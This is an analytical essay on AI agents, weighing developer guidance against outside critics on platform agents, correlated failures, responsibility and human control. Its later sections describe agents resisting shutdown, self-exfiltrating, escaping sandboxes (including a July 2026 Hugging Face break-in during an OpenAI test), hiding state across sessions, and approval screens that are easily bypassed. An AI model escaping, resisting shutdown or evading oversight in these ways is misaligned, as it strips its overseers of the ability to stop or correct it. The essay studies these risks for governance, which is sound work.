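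The companion's maker in this scenario needn't want anyone to become intolerant, but *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) concerns companies that do have something to gain. It predicts that the first successful agents will by default be "platform agents", which a large online platform, or a company that hopes to become one, controls and runs according to its own business logic. Users may find it convenient to use an agent from a company they already know, and established platforms can buy or obstruct newcomers. The paper expects such agents to increase surveillance, give platforms more control over what people pay attention to, and help them take a larger cut of transactions.

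Suppose a shopper asks a platform's agent for a good, cheap kettle. The agent recommends a decent one from a seller that pays the platform a high commission, and doesn't mention a slightly better one that costs less on another site. The shopper gets a working kettle and has no reason to complain. After a year, the shopper may have stopped visiting other shops, and sellers may feel they have to pay the commission, which they then add to their prices. An approval screen wouldn't help, because it would show the shopper only what the agent had chosen.

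At least one developer, Google DeepMind (2024), raised two of the outsiders' main concerns before the Ada study or the multi-agent report came out. Its post about advanced assistants said that people's relationships with them should preserve the user's autonomy and not rest on emotional or material dependence. It also said that assistants would have to deal with "users and non-users alike" and would need to cooperate to avoid collective action problems, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

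### OpenAI's four indirect impacts

OpenAI had named some of these concerns even earlier, in the final part of its 2023 white paper, which covers harms from the combined effects of many systems and from society's reaction to them. Shavit and colleagues expected unforeseen effects, as there had been with electricity and computers, but they identified four effects that society would probably need to address.

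One of these harms is called an adoption race. In one example, coding agents write software quickly but occasionally leave serious security flaws. A company suspects that a competitor is using them without supervision, fears losing customers and does the same. Soon every company's software is open to attack, even if each company would have preferred to go slower. Because the agents usually work well, a company in a hurry can more easily overlook their rare but important failures.

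In their section on jobs, Shavit and colleagues argue that agents will widen the range of work that counts as routine, since they can gather context and adapt to surprises. Some workers might lose their jobs or find that their skills are no longer scarce. Agents could also help people retrain, or give small firms expertise that used to be hard to get. Shavit and colleagues don't predict which effects will be larger, but they say governments may need active policies to share the benefits widely.

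Agents could also change the balance between attack and defence. Computer networks still depend on people to notice and respond to attacks, and those people can keep up partly because human attackers are limited in number. Defenders will be overwhelmed if agents automate attacks but not the response, and will gain if agents make monitoring cheaper than attacking. Shavit and colleagues say it is hard to know in advance which will happen in any given field, and suggest investing in technologies that favour defenders.

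The last effect is correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once or in the same way. Systems built on similar data tend to share weaknesses, and attackers have already found that text used to corrupt one language model often works on others. Agents might also spread failures by communicating with one another. Shavit and colleagues illustrate the danger with a company that keeps a few staff to handle the 1% of cases in which its loan-approval chatbot fails.

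Suppose the company receives 10,000 applications a day and about 100 fail. Five employees who can each process 20 a day could usually handle these. If the failures are independent, the daily number will rarely be much above 130, so one or two more employees would be enough. But if a fault stops every chatbot, all 10,000 applications go to the five employees, who would need 100 working days to process them. To be ready for this, the company would have to employ 500 people, 495 of whom would normally have nothing to do.

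The average failure rate doesn't reveal this danger. A system that fails on one application in every hundred has the same 1% failure rate as one that works perfectly for 99 days and then fails completely for a day, but only the second needs 500 people. As Shavit and colleagues point out, an employee who worries about a total failure will find it hard to justify the cost of extra staff, because nothing in the company's daily experience suggests it will happen. Staff who rarely process loans may also lose the skill, so the company could become dependent on the chatbots even if it kept enough people. If other lenders use the same model, applicants won't be able to go elsewhere on the day it fails.

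### How the lists compare

Developer guidance and outside accounts overlap more than the criticism of developers suggests. The OpenAI paper's discussion of correlated failures closely matches what Hammond and colleagues say about many agents sharing a few underlying models. Both papers also cover the risks of races between competitors and of cyberattacks becoming easier. The OpenAI paper has a section on jobs, a topic missing from the multi-agent report's ten headings, which reflect the group's technical expertise.

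Together, the lists also point to a tradeoff that neither discusses. In the driving experiment, models with the same training got in each other's way much less often than models with different training. But similar agents are also more likely to fail together, which is why Hammond and colleagues recommend more variety among agents and the models they use. A city of identical cars might nearly always clear the road for ambulances, until a fault stopped all of them at once. If someone wrote shared rules of the road for different models, those rules might reduce both risks.

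OpenAI offered some remedies for the systemic harms it identified. Shavit and colleagues say that the seven practices may address these harms "at least in part" and that a full answer will need cooperation across the industry and measures by society. For correlated failures, they suggest monitoring the whole ecosystem of agents to catch widespread problems early, and they ask policymakers and others to make sure that backup arrangements can survive a total failure. These suggestions outline a practice but don't assign specific parties to carry it out. They don't specify how many staff the lender should keep, or what a model developer owes the thousands of businesses that would stop working if its model did.

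The white paper notes that large firms have advantages in capital and data, and warns that governments, especially authoritarian ones, could use agent monitoring as a means of control. It doesn't consider the power that model developers themselves gain when much of the economy runs on their systems. Chan and colleagues' paper, which the white paper cites, had already raised that concern about a "coding elite", so the omission is unlikely to be due to ignorance.

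People who never chose to use an agent get more attention. Shavit and colleagues discuss the victims of scams, say that some people will be harmed by agents they had no chance to identify, and ask how an outsider could tell a user that their agent is causing harm. In each case a particular agent has caused the injury, whereas the driver who pays more for petrol and the reader of a garbled news story have no particular agent to complain about. The multi-agent report covers these diffuse harms better, and also considers people whose own agents are weaker than everyone else's. Someone with a cheap assistant might do worse in every negotiation with people who can afford a better one. The report suggests that governments could subsidise access, though this wouldn't help anyone who would rather not have an agent.

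The white paper treats not using an agent as a choice for one user or one task, and doesn't ask whether a company should keep a whole kind of agent off the market. Hammond and colleagues go only slightly further. They say in one sentence, citing Mitchell and colleagues, that not deploying agents could avoid making some conflicts worse. They later say that nobody yet knows what restrictions on groups of agents should contain or where they would be feasible. The clearest outside statement against building certain agents is still the Hugging Face paper, which hardly discusses what agents do to one another.

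### Whether one company can fix a collective problem

OpenAI's white paper has an answer to the charge that it left these harms to others, which is that developers can't and shouldn't settle such questions alone. The example of the coding agents supports this. A company that checks its code carefully while its rivals don't may lose its customers, and the industry's software will be almost as insecure as before. Few people would also want OpenAI to decide a country's employment policy.

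Hammond and colleagues accept this but draw a different conclusion. They say that many multi-agent risks are collective action problems, so private companies without shared rules will probably not do enough and governments should step in. They expect companies to build some of the necessary tools, such as protocols that let agents communicate, because these make agents more useful and bring in revenue. Incident reporting and monitoring are less profitable, so governments might have to support them. Governments could also help developers test their agents together, which commercial secrecy discourages. Financial markets offer other examples to follow, such as automatic halts to trading when prices move too sharply.

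Some people on the developers' side agree. Gabriel (2024), writing for Google DeepMind, says that good outcomes when many assistants interact will probably require policy as well as technical work, and calls for research on how assistants affect each other and society. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), also from Google, proposes a framework for handing tasks to agents, with clear roles, reputations and ways to check that an agent has done the work. Companies that spoke to the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, asked for common standards.

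The developers' reply is much weaker for some harms than for others. No company can stop an adoption race by itself, but a model developer has a good deal of control over correlated failures in its own model. Hammond and colleagues point out that a single update could accidentally cut off a huge number of the agents that depend on the model. The developer could introduce updates gradually, keep the old version available and warn customers to plan for a failure, without its competitors' agreement. The DRCF's notes similarly suggest releasing new capabilities in steps and monitoring them in real time. A platform can also decide by itself whether its shopping agent should favour sellers that pay commission, although it might lose money if it doesn't favour them.

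The outsiders' answer depends on governments being willing to act. *The new politics of AI*, a briefing from the British think tank IPPR, argues that agents need a new kind of policymaking and that simply speeding up the use of AI probably won't produce public value. But the announcement for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Dilemmas and Regulation of Delegation*, an event on its research, says UK and EU policy seems to be moving towards economic growth and simpler regulation. Agents also operate across borders, and Hammond and colleagues note that international oversight of AI has traditionally been slow.

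## Who is responsible when many parties share an agent

It can be unclear who is responsible for a harm, whether thousands of agents cause it together or it is an ordinary accident with one agent and one victim. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an assistant that was supposed to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and instead bought a plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer, the deployer and the user could each have prevented this, and so could the airline, by requiring a person to confirm the purchase. Each of the four can therefore blame the other three. At worst, Shavit and colleagues add, the blame may fall on someone who couldn't reasonably have prevented the accident.

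The outside accounts cite two works on the danger of unclear responsibility, one about supply chains and one about the people who operate automated machines. Two older ideas, the problem of many hands and the responsibility gap, are also relevant. The four are easy to confuse, but each traces the difficulty to a different source, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Too many contributors

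The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) summarises her argument that groups or organisations usually produce computer systems, which may include components that others developed. Nissenbaum also named three other barriers to accountability: bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it.

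One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a certain wrong series of commands, the machine could deliver a dose while its screen showed that it hadn't, so the technician would deliver another. So many people had worked on the machine, from programmers to executives, that it was hard to tell which individuals were responsible. It was easier to identify a responsible company, the manufacturer, which patients or their families could sue.

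In the cheesecake case, suppose the deployer is a firm of 30 people. A designer removed the confirmation step because customers found it annoying, a manager agreed, and a tester never thought of flights. None of them did anything very bad, but together they released an assistant that can spend hundreds of dollars without asking. Treating the firm as a single party solves much of the problem inside the firm, but it doesn't settle the argument between the firm, the model developer, the user and the airline. The same problem can arise when many people build a faulty lift, so it doesn't depend on the agent being clever or unpredictable.

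### Too little control

The responsibility gap would exist even if one person had built the whole assistant. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which includes knowing the relevant facts. With ordinary machines, the instructions determine who has control. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

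Machines that learn while they work make responsibility harder to assign. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since it was installed, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the delay. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

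According to *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022), most philosophers think a person is responsible for an event only if they had some control over whether it happened and knew, or should have known, that their actions could lead to it. The system can't be blamed instead, because it has no intentions and no sense of right and wrong. Goetze compares blaming it to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather.

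The cheesecake accident is a weak example of a responsibility gap. Nobody could have predicted a flight to Japan, but anyone who lets an unreliable assistant spend money can predict that it will eventually buy something foolish. Matthias thinks that foreseeing the kind of mistake isn't enough to make someone responsible. He says that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't help to decide who is responsible for the one that fails. But he also accepts that a manufacturer who didn't warn buyers properly might be responsible for selling the lift at all. The same reasoning applies to many accidents with agents, because people can control whether to sell or use an agent even when they can't control its next step. It applies less well to kinds of harm that nobody has seen before.

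*The risks of autonomous machines*, a philosophical paper, denies that responsibility gaps exist. It argues that some harms may be nobody's fault, and that where blame is appropriate, it belongs indirectly to people such as the designers, manufacturers or regulators, depending on whether they built a machine with a morally acceptable level of risk. Goetze accepts that computing professionals may not deserve blame for what their systems do, but argues that their special connection to the systems they design gives them a moral duty to take responsibility anyway. Similarly, a dog's owner might pay for a neighbour's damaged flowerbed without having done anything wrong.

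Goetze's position addresses the hypocrisy he sees in technologists who accept praise for their inventions but use uncertainty about responsibility to avoid repairing the damage. It is more helpful to an engineer who feels guilty than to the person with the plane ticket, who needs a refund that only a company is likely to pay.

### Blame for the nearest person

People usually find someone to blame after an accident, and it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

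Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored recurring problems with a clogged filter. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software misidentified her, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time. The local police chief still suggested that Uber was unlikely to be at fault and left open charges against the safety driver. Elish argues that people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine they have been watching for hours, so a system that relies on them to do this sets them up to fail. She doesn't claim that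 the operators did nothing wrong.

The user who clicks "approve" on an agent's action is in a similar position. Suppose the deployer responds to the cheesecake accident by adding an approval screen. The next customer approves flour, then cream cheese, then an item described only by a reference number, which turns out to be a flight. The screen only appears to close the responsibility gap, because the customer has little more control over the purchases than before, while the deployer has gained a record of their consent. Shavit and colleagues note that a human in the loop can serve purposes other than reliability, such as assigning liability.

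Elish studies public perceptions of blame, mostly in the US, rather than legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often crumple zones form. She gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. The technicians' only sign that the machine had malfunctioned was patients saying they felt pain, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects crumple zones to form mainly after highly publicised accidents. The cheesecake customer bears the cost even without publicity, because the money has already left their account.

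### Companies that can't see one another

Cobbe and colleagues think the problem of many hands doesn't fully describe modern software. Research on it tends to look at a single organisation, or at a vendor that combines other people's components into one product. In what they call an algorithmic supply chain, each company keeps control of its own service, and data flows between the services to produce a result. A home thermostat, for example, may depend on a national weather service, which depends on thermometers that other organisations own. These organisations may not know about one another, and they never agreed to work together to heat a particular house. The companies and their connections also keep changing.

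Each company can therefore see only part of the chain, a limit known as the accountability horizon. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in language models, gives the example of standing instructions, which every organisation in the chain can add to a model, often without the others knowing what they are. A shopping app might tell its assistant to prefer authentic products, while a travel company's tool tells any assistant that uses it to suggest flights whenever a customer mentions a country. Neither instruction is unreasonable, but together they could result in a shopper getting a ticket to Japan. The paper leaves open whether an organisation should answer only for the instructions it adds or also for how they interact with everyone else's.

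According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), companies in the chain may also withhold what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons. In other cases, a company doesn't know it has created a risk, because the danger appears only when a customer uses the combined system.

Cobbe and colleagues define accountability as an arrangement in which someone has to explain their actions to a body, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. By this definition, it isn't enough for the cheesecake customer to learn who was at fault. They also need someone with the power to demand explanations from every company involved. The app's customer service can't explain why the model chose a flight, the model developer might be able to find out but has no reason to reply to a stranger, and the airline will say that it sold a valid ticket. Even finding out which companies to ask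 may be difficult. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have done relatively little to document the relationships between organisations in AI supply chains.

### "At least one human entity"

Shavit and colleagues conclude that "at least one human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. The entity can be a person, a company or another legal body, but not the AI system alone. Their reason is economic, in that whoever has to answer for a harm has an incentive to prevent it. They mention more radical ideas, such as giving agents legal personhood and requiring them to carry insurance, but prefer to begin with agreed practices for developers, deployers and users.

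Under the rule, the deployer and the developer can't both escape responsibility by blaming the AI, but the rule doesn't determine which of them is responsible. In a footnote, Shavit and colleagues say that their three roles are not a framework for allocating responsibility, which may depend on the setting. More of the responsibility may fall on the doctor if a hospital uses an agent to diagnose patients, and more on the company if it sells the agent to the public as a personal diagnostic tool. In another footnote, Shavit and colleagues leave aside how companies that share a role should divide their duties, although OpenAI shares the deployer's role in the paper's own example of a scheduling assistant.

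Read literally, the rule lets the user be the accountable entity every time, since a user who absorbs the cost of a ticket to Japan is human. That would defeat the rule's purpose, because the user can do little to make the assistant more reliable. Shavit and colleagues want to reduce harm as efficiently as possible, which implies that the duty should usually go to whoever can most easily prevent the accident. In the cheesecake case this is probably the deployer, who could have required confirmation for any unusually large purchase. The paper provides the reasoning for this conclusion but doesn't draw it.

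The rule is also in tension with the white paper's method of judging each party against agreed practices. Suppose the developer tested the model carefully, the deployer required approval for large purchases, the user read every screen, and the agent still lost the money in a way nobody had thought of. No party would have fallen short of the agreed practices, but the rule would still require someone to be held responsible.

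One solution is strict liability, which makes a party pay whether or not it was careless. On Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, a reviewer of Cobbe and colleagues' paper says the problem of many hands had already prompted arguments for strict liability. Another proposal was enterprise liability, which places the cost on the business instead of any careless individual. But the reviewer accepts Cobbe and colleagues' point that often no single party in a supply chain can legitimately be held responsible. Even under strict liability, a legislature or court would have to choose who pays.

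Several of the white paper's open questions are about this choice. Shavit and colleagues ask when a user becomes responsible for the result of using an agent in a way the deployer didn't intend. They ask how to divide responsibility for an agent's habits between the deployer and a model developer who may never have meant its model for that purpose. They also ask whether a user should, before approving an action, make sure there is a way to recover if the agent stops halfway.

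They are a little firmer about serious harm in progress. They say a deployer or data-centre operator could bear some of the responsibility if it was able to shut down an agent that was causing significant harm and didn't. They also want society to decide in advance how responsible each party will be for an agent it has lost control of. A company that expects to pay for the harm a runaway agent causes has a reason to invest in controls.

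The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was simpler in one respect, because OpenAI both trained the models and ran the test, so there was no downstream party to blame. Hugging Face was an outsider that had not agreed to any terms of use, but the rule still covers it because the rule applies to every direct harm, including harm to non-customers.

### Harms that fall outside the rule

The word "direct" excludes the combined effects of many agents. One of Shavit and colleagues' examples is a news article that every company's agents leave out of their recommendations because the companies trained their models on data with the same bias. If only one agent ignored the article, its users could find it elsewhere. When every agent ignores it, the public may never hear of it, although no single agent has done much harm.

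OpenAI's most definite principle about accountability would hold someone responsible for each small omission, if that counted as a harm at all, but no one for the article's disappearance, where responsibility is most diffuse. The newspaper would have to show which of several companies caused its loss, and each could truthfully reply that the article would have disappeared even without its help. Compensating the newspaper might not be enough either, since readers lose something too.

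Direct and indirect harms are also not always easy to distinguish. An agent that rejects a qualified loan applicant harms that person directly. If every lender uses the same model, the applicant has no alternative, and much of the harm comes from the market as a whole. A court could hold the first lender responsible for the rejection but would struggle to assign responsibility for the lack of an alternative.

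### Agreed practices or unequal power

OpenAI's white paper treats responsibility largely as a coordination problem that agreed practices could solve. On this view, the confusion in the cheesecake case comes from a lack of shared expectations. If everyone knew that deployers must ask for confirmation before buying a flight, a deployer who didn't ask would have no excuse.

Cobbe and colleagues see unequal power as well as confusion. A company that offers its AI model as an online service runs it on its own infrastructure, so it keeps control of the model while thousands of customers build products on it. Smaller customers usually accept a standard contract they can't negotiate. Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers try to structure these arrangements to keep as much control and commercial advantage as possible while minimising their legal risk. A few large providers also supply so many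 industries that most customers can't easily avoid them. In an interview with ai@cam (2023), the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, Cobbe and Singh said the concentration of power in these supply chains needs to be monitored.

If they are right, a list of agreed practices could make things worse, because the most powerful parties would have the most say in writing it. OpenAI's own list gives most of the duties to deployers and users. A small firm that accepted those duties in a contract could have to pay for faults in a model it can't inspect. The firm would become a crumple zone, absorbing the blame while the model's reputation stayed intact and everyone else kept using it.

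The critics' account is strongest on who controls the model and weaker on who knows most about a particular use. A model developer sees how its model behaves across many products, and may know about weaknesses that no single deployer would discover. But as Shavit and colleagues point out, a deployer may know much more about the field the agent works in. A company selling software to hospitals should understand hospitals better than OpenAI does. Cobbe and colleagues also argue mainly from how the industry is organised, and they don't propose concrete ways to divide responsibility.

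*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. It also says that this division shouldn't reduce the responsibility of the regulated organisation that uses the AI. In the cheesecake case, the model contributed most directly, because it chose the flight. The model developer probably knew most about how often such mistakes happen. The deployer controlled which purchases went through without approval, and it and the airline could have prevented this one most easily. The user controlled only whether to use the assistant and how much to trust it.

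For a plane ticket, this test sensibly puts most of the cost on the deployer and some on the model developer. It would be harder to apply if the factors conflicted, for example if the party with the most knowledge had no control over the product. A court would then have to decide how much weight to give each factor. Still, the test makes it difficult to leave the whole burden with the user, as OpenAI's rule allows.

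### Anthropic's layers and its advice to security chiefs

Anthropic describes each of an agent's four layers as both a source of capability and a possible point of oversight. It doesn't assign the layers to particular companies, but OpenAI's three roles suggest who could usually act at each one.

| Layer | Who can usually change it | What they could have done about the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model developer | Train the model to ask before it spends a large sum |
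| Harness | The deployer | Require confirmation for every purchase |
| Tools | The deployer, the user and the company behind each tool | Leave out flight booking, or limit the amount |
| Environment | The deployer, the user or the user's employer | Keep the agent away from saved payment cards |

The layers make it easier to see what each party could have done, but not who should have done it, because a change to any one of the four layers would have prevented the purchase. Anthropic is right that security depends on choices by "every party involved", but that is also why everyone in the cheesecake case can blame everyone else.

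*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), advice to security chiefs from Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, sorts agents by whose identity they use. Agents at one end have their own accounts and do a single job for a business with as little access as possible. Agents at the other end use an employee's login, for example on the employee's own laptop. Clinton says that in these cases "the person at the keyboard is accountable for the outcome", as they would be for anything else done with their login. Agents in between carry someone's identity into systems the person isn't watching. Clinton says that accountability becomes ambiguous here, and that this is how incidents become impossible to explain.

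Clinton's answer is clearer than anything in OpenAI's white paper about who is responsible inside a company, and he is candid about the unclear cases. But his clearest answer is also the one most likely to create a crumple zone. In Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office work, Anthropic trains the model and designs the product, while an administrator decides which systems the agent can connect to and can limit what it does in each. The employee chooses the task and authorises the connections, then becomes accountable for the outcome, even though other people made most of the important decisions. Clinton also says that the agent increasingly runs in the cloud. An employee who starts a task and goes to lunch is no longer at the keyboard, so a case that looked clear becomes ambiguous.

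Agents with their own accounts are a different case because no human identity is attached to them. Clinton expects people with the proper authority to accept the risks of such agents deliberately, and recommends a risk register and a council of executives to support them. These steps identify who approved an agent, which is useful when something goes wrong, but they don't show whether that person understood what the agent might do a few months later.

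An example from Anthropic shows why this matters. The company used an agent to help respond to security incidents by reading system logs, drafting reports, and posting messages in Slack, the workplace chat service. In November 2025 the company moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During a later incident, the agent found the cause before any human arrived and messaged a coding agent to ask for a fix. A person reviewed the code before it went live.

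Clinton presents this as evidence that the controls worked, and they did. If the fix had been faulty and the reviewer had missed the fault, responsibility would have been harder to assign. One group had given the first agent access to Slack, someone had approved the new model, others had set up the coding agent, and the reviewer would have been the last person to touch the code. People would tend to blame the reviewer, who might have been tired and had just arrived in the middle of an emergency.

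Anthropic could sort this out internally because it trained the model, built both agents and could read the logs. A customer in the same position would depend on a model developer whose upgrade had changed the agent's behaviour, even though the customer hadn't changed its tools, permissions or instructions. A contract could settle in advance who pays for accidents that follow an upgrade. Clinton tells security chiefs to ask vendors which controls they can demonstrate, but he doesn't suggest asking which losses the vendors will cover.

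## Whether people can keep control of agents

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and an accountant has to approve each payment. The company could lose control of the agent in several ways. The accountant might approve 200 payments in a morning without reading them. The agent might find a way to keep paying after the accountant has revoked its access. Or, ten years later, the company and its competitors might have no one left who can pay a supplier without an agent.

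Writers on agents use "loss of control" for three problems that need different remedies, so it helps to name them separately. Oversight fails when a person has the authority to review or stop an agent but can't do so in practice. Escape happens when an agent gets outside the limits its operators set, or resists their attempts to correct it or shut it down. Dependence happens when a society hands over functions to agents and can't take them back without losses that no one would accept.

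Official definitions of "loss of control" differ. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the science with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries. It uses the term only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. It calls escape by AI systems "active" loss of control and dependence on them "passive", and its chapter on the subject covers only the active kind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes both. The table shows where the main documents deal with each problem.

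| Document | Failed oversight | Escape or resistance | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2023 | Long chains of decisions are hard to explain | Systems may seek power as a step towards other goals | Communities lose the ability to govern themselves |
| Shavit and colleagues, 2023 | Users approve too many actions too quickly | An agent resists shutdown or copies itself elsewhere | Nobody can afford to switch the system off |
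| Mitchell and colleagues, 2025 | Users trust an agent because it is usually right | An agent writes code that overrides human control | Not one of their 14 values |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Users tune out repeated requests for approval | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | People accept automated mistakes | The subject of the chapter on loss of control | A short discussion of lost skills and judgement |

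### What OpenAI wrote about shutdown and escape

OpenAI's white paper addresses all three problems and is surprisingly direct about escape. Shavit and colleagues call the ability to turn an agent off a crude but critical backstop. They want users to have a stop button, and they want to be sure the agent can't interfere with it, whether through a malfunction or because it has acquired self-preservation as an instrumental goal.

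Shavit and colleagues suggest that model developers or deployers design agents to put a graceful shutdown above every other goal, including the task itself. If an agent has started other agents, the user should be able to stop those too. Other parties should also be able to stop an agent, because a user, such as a criminal running a scam, may not want to stop one that is harming somebody else. The company that runs the product or the data centre that supplies the hardware could do this, but they would need to know roughly which agents they were running, and gathering that information could invade users' privacy. They also consider automatic shutdowns, triggered by warning signs such as a flood of new jobs from unknown accounts.

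They then ask what happens if nobody can use the switch. One possibility is that people have come to depend on the agent, as they do on the banking system or the electric grid, which nobody can shut down without very significant costs. The other is that the agent has "self-exfiltrated", meaning it has copied its own code to computers its operators can't reach. For both cases, they propose that companies stay liable even after losing control of an agent, which gives companies a reason to invest in controls.

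This kind of liability gives companies an incentive to take precautions beforehand. It has no effect on an agent that is already running somewhere else, and the incentive weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A start-up worth $5 million has about as much reason to fear a $50 million accident as a $5 billion one. Compulsory insurance might help, since an insurer would have its own reasons to check a company's controls, but Shavit and colleagues mention it only as part of a more radical proposal by other scholars.

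They list the likelihood of this among their open questions, asking how realistic it is for an agent to resist shutdown in the near term and what signs might appear beforehand. They also ask whether an agent should ever be able to prevent its own termination. An agent helping in a medical emergency perhaps shouldn't stop halfway because someone shut it down by mistake. But a malfunctioning agent, or an attacker who has hijacked one, could use the same exception to avoid shutdown.

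Two of the other questions became pressing in July 2026. One was how a developer can test whether a sandbox will hold an agent without risking its escape from that sandbox or a larger one around it. The other was whether automatic monitors should look for agents that store information on the internet to retrieve in a later session, when the user assumes each session starts from nothing.

### What later advice to builders kept

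Anthropic's April 2026 post on trustworthy agents treats control mostly as a matter of the permissions users set, and the dangers it names are misunderstandings and attacks. The post doesn't discuss agents that get around their permissions by themselves or resist a user who tries to stop them, although Anthropic's earlier letter to NIST described agents that found such workarounds without any attacker.

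The post describes training that encourages the agent to hand control back. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforces the choice to pause instead of assuming. The constitution that guides Claude's training favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" for the same reason. This is a softer version of OpenAI's principle, which was that an agent should stop when its user tells it to. Anthropic describes an agent that stops when it is unsure, and an agent could do either without doing the other. OpenAI's 2025 handbook for product teams had moved in the same direction as Anthropic, since its advice on stopping mostly concerns an agent that hands over control when it gets stuck.

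Anthropic is more cautious than the white paper about agents that start other agents. It points out that a workflow split among several subagents no longer appears as a single thread of actions, and says it is still exploring how users can understand and steer such a workflow. A user running eight agents may be able to stop each one but not know which one to stop.

The companies are still concerned about agents escaping human control. According to Bengio and colleagues, most leading developers now evaluate new models for abilities that could help a system undermine control, such as planning on its own or evading oversight. The subject has moved from advice for product teams to developers' own tests of their models. There is a reasonable case for this change, because a team building an expenses agent can't retrain the underlying model.

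But Bengio and colleagues also list three features of an agent's surroundings that affect the risk: the importance of the systems it touches, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. Product teams have considerable control over all three. A team that has read only about the risks from misunderstandings and attackers may never consider what its agent could do with a password someone left on the same server.

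### A disagreement that rests on a shared assumption

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with developers that enough care can make every agent acceptable. They would ban the highest of their five levels of agent.

Below that level, though, they accept agents for much the same reason developers do, because people keep some control. Both positions depend on that control being real. If the person in the loop approves whatever the agent proposes, OpenAI's precaution produces little more than a record of consent, and the semi-autonomous agents that Mitchell and colleagues would permit are not much better supervised than the ones they would ban. Chan and colleagues' proposal to keep highly agentic systems out of sectors such as energy or criminal justice is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing a mistake in time.

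### The rubber stamp

Shavit and colleagues worried that approvals would turn into a "rubber stamp". A user may lack the context to understand what an action will do, and one with many actions to approve has to decide on each quickly.

Checking every approval request properly would take more time than most people would accept. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and one request in 2,000 would do serious harm. A user who gives each request three seconds spends ten minutes a day on approvals. Opening the file and reading what would change might take two minutes per request, or six hours and 40 minutes a day.

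Shavit and colleagues ask whether minimum review times would help. A 30-second delay would stop users from approving an action in three seconds, but the delays would add up to 100 minutes a day, which users might spend reading email. Anthropic's Plan Mode requires fewer approvals, but each one covers much more, and users have to foresee problems that would be easier to spot one step at a time.

Psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, long before agents existed. Researchers have observed it in aviation and medical diagnosis. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Approval screens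 usually also make objecting harder than agreeing, since agreeing takes one click while objecting means working out what is wrong and explaining it. The experiment didn't involve supervising agents, so the size of the effect may be different there.

Figures from real products are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, experienced users granted automatic approval more often but also interrupted more. Anthropic's April post adds that on complex tasks users interrupt Claude only slightly more, while Claude checks in much more. Anthropic presents this as a sign that its training works, and it may be. But it also means that most of the extra caution on hard tasks comes from the agent, which helps only when the agent recognizes its uncertainty. Microsoft's red team found that human approval was the easiest safeguard to bypass consistently. None of these findings shows how often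 people approve something harmful in ordinary work.

### How software developers supervise coding agents

Interviews can at least show what people do when they are supposed to be in control. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents every day. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, chose experienced people because they were likely to understand the limits of agents, and expected less experienced people to find supervision harder.

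The interviews revealed four kinds of oversight, two of which happen before the agent starts. Developers write standing instructions and restrictions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They also plan the work with the agent and break it into small pieces that are easier to check. While the agent works, they can watch its actions and reasoning, and afterwards they can review what it produced.

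Most of the developers never looked at the agent's reasoning while it was working, perhaps because the tasks were small enough to judge from the result. Those who did notice a problem partway through found it hard to correct. They could stop the agent, but this mostly meant starting over. One developer said that giving an agent the right context didn't get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and begin again.

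Developers talked most about reviewing the finished work, and they relied on four shortcuts to do it:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, or the agent's summary of it, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they were working in an area they didn't know.

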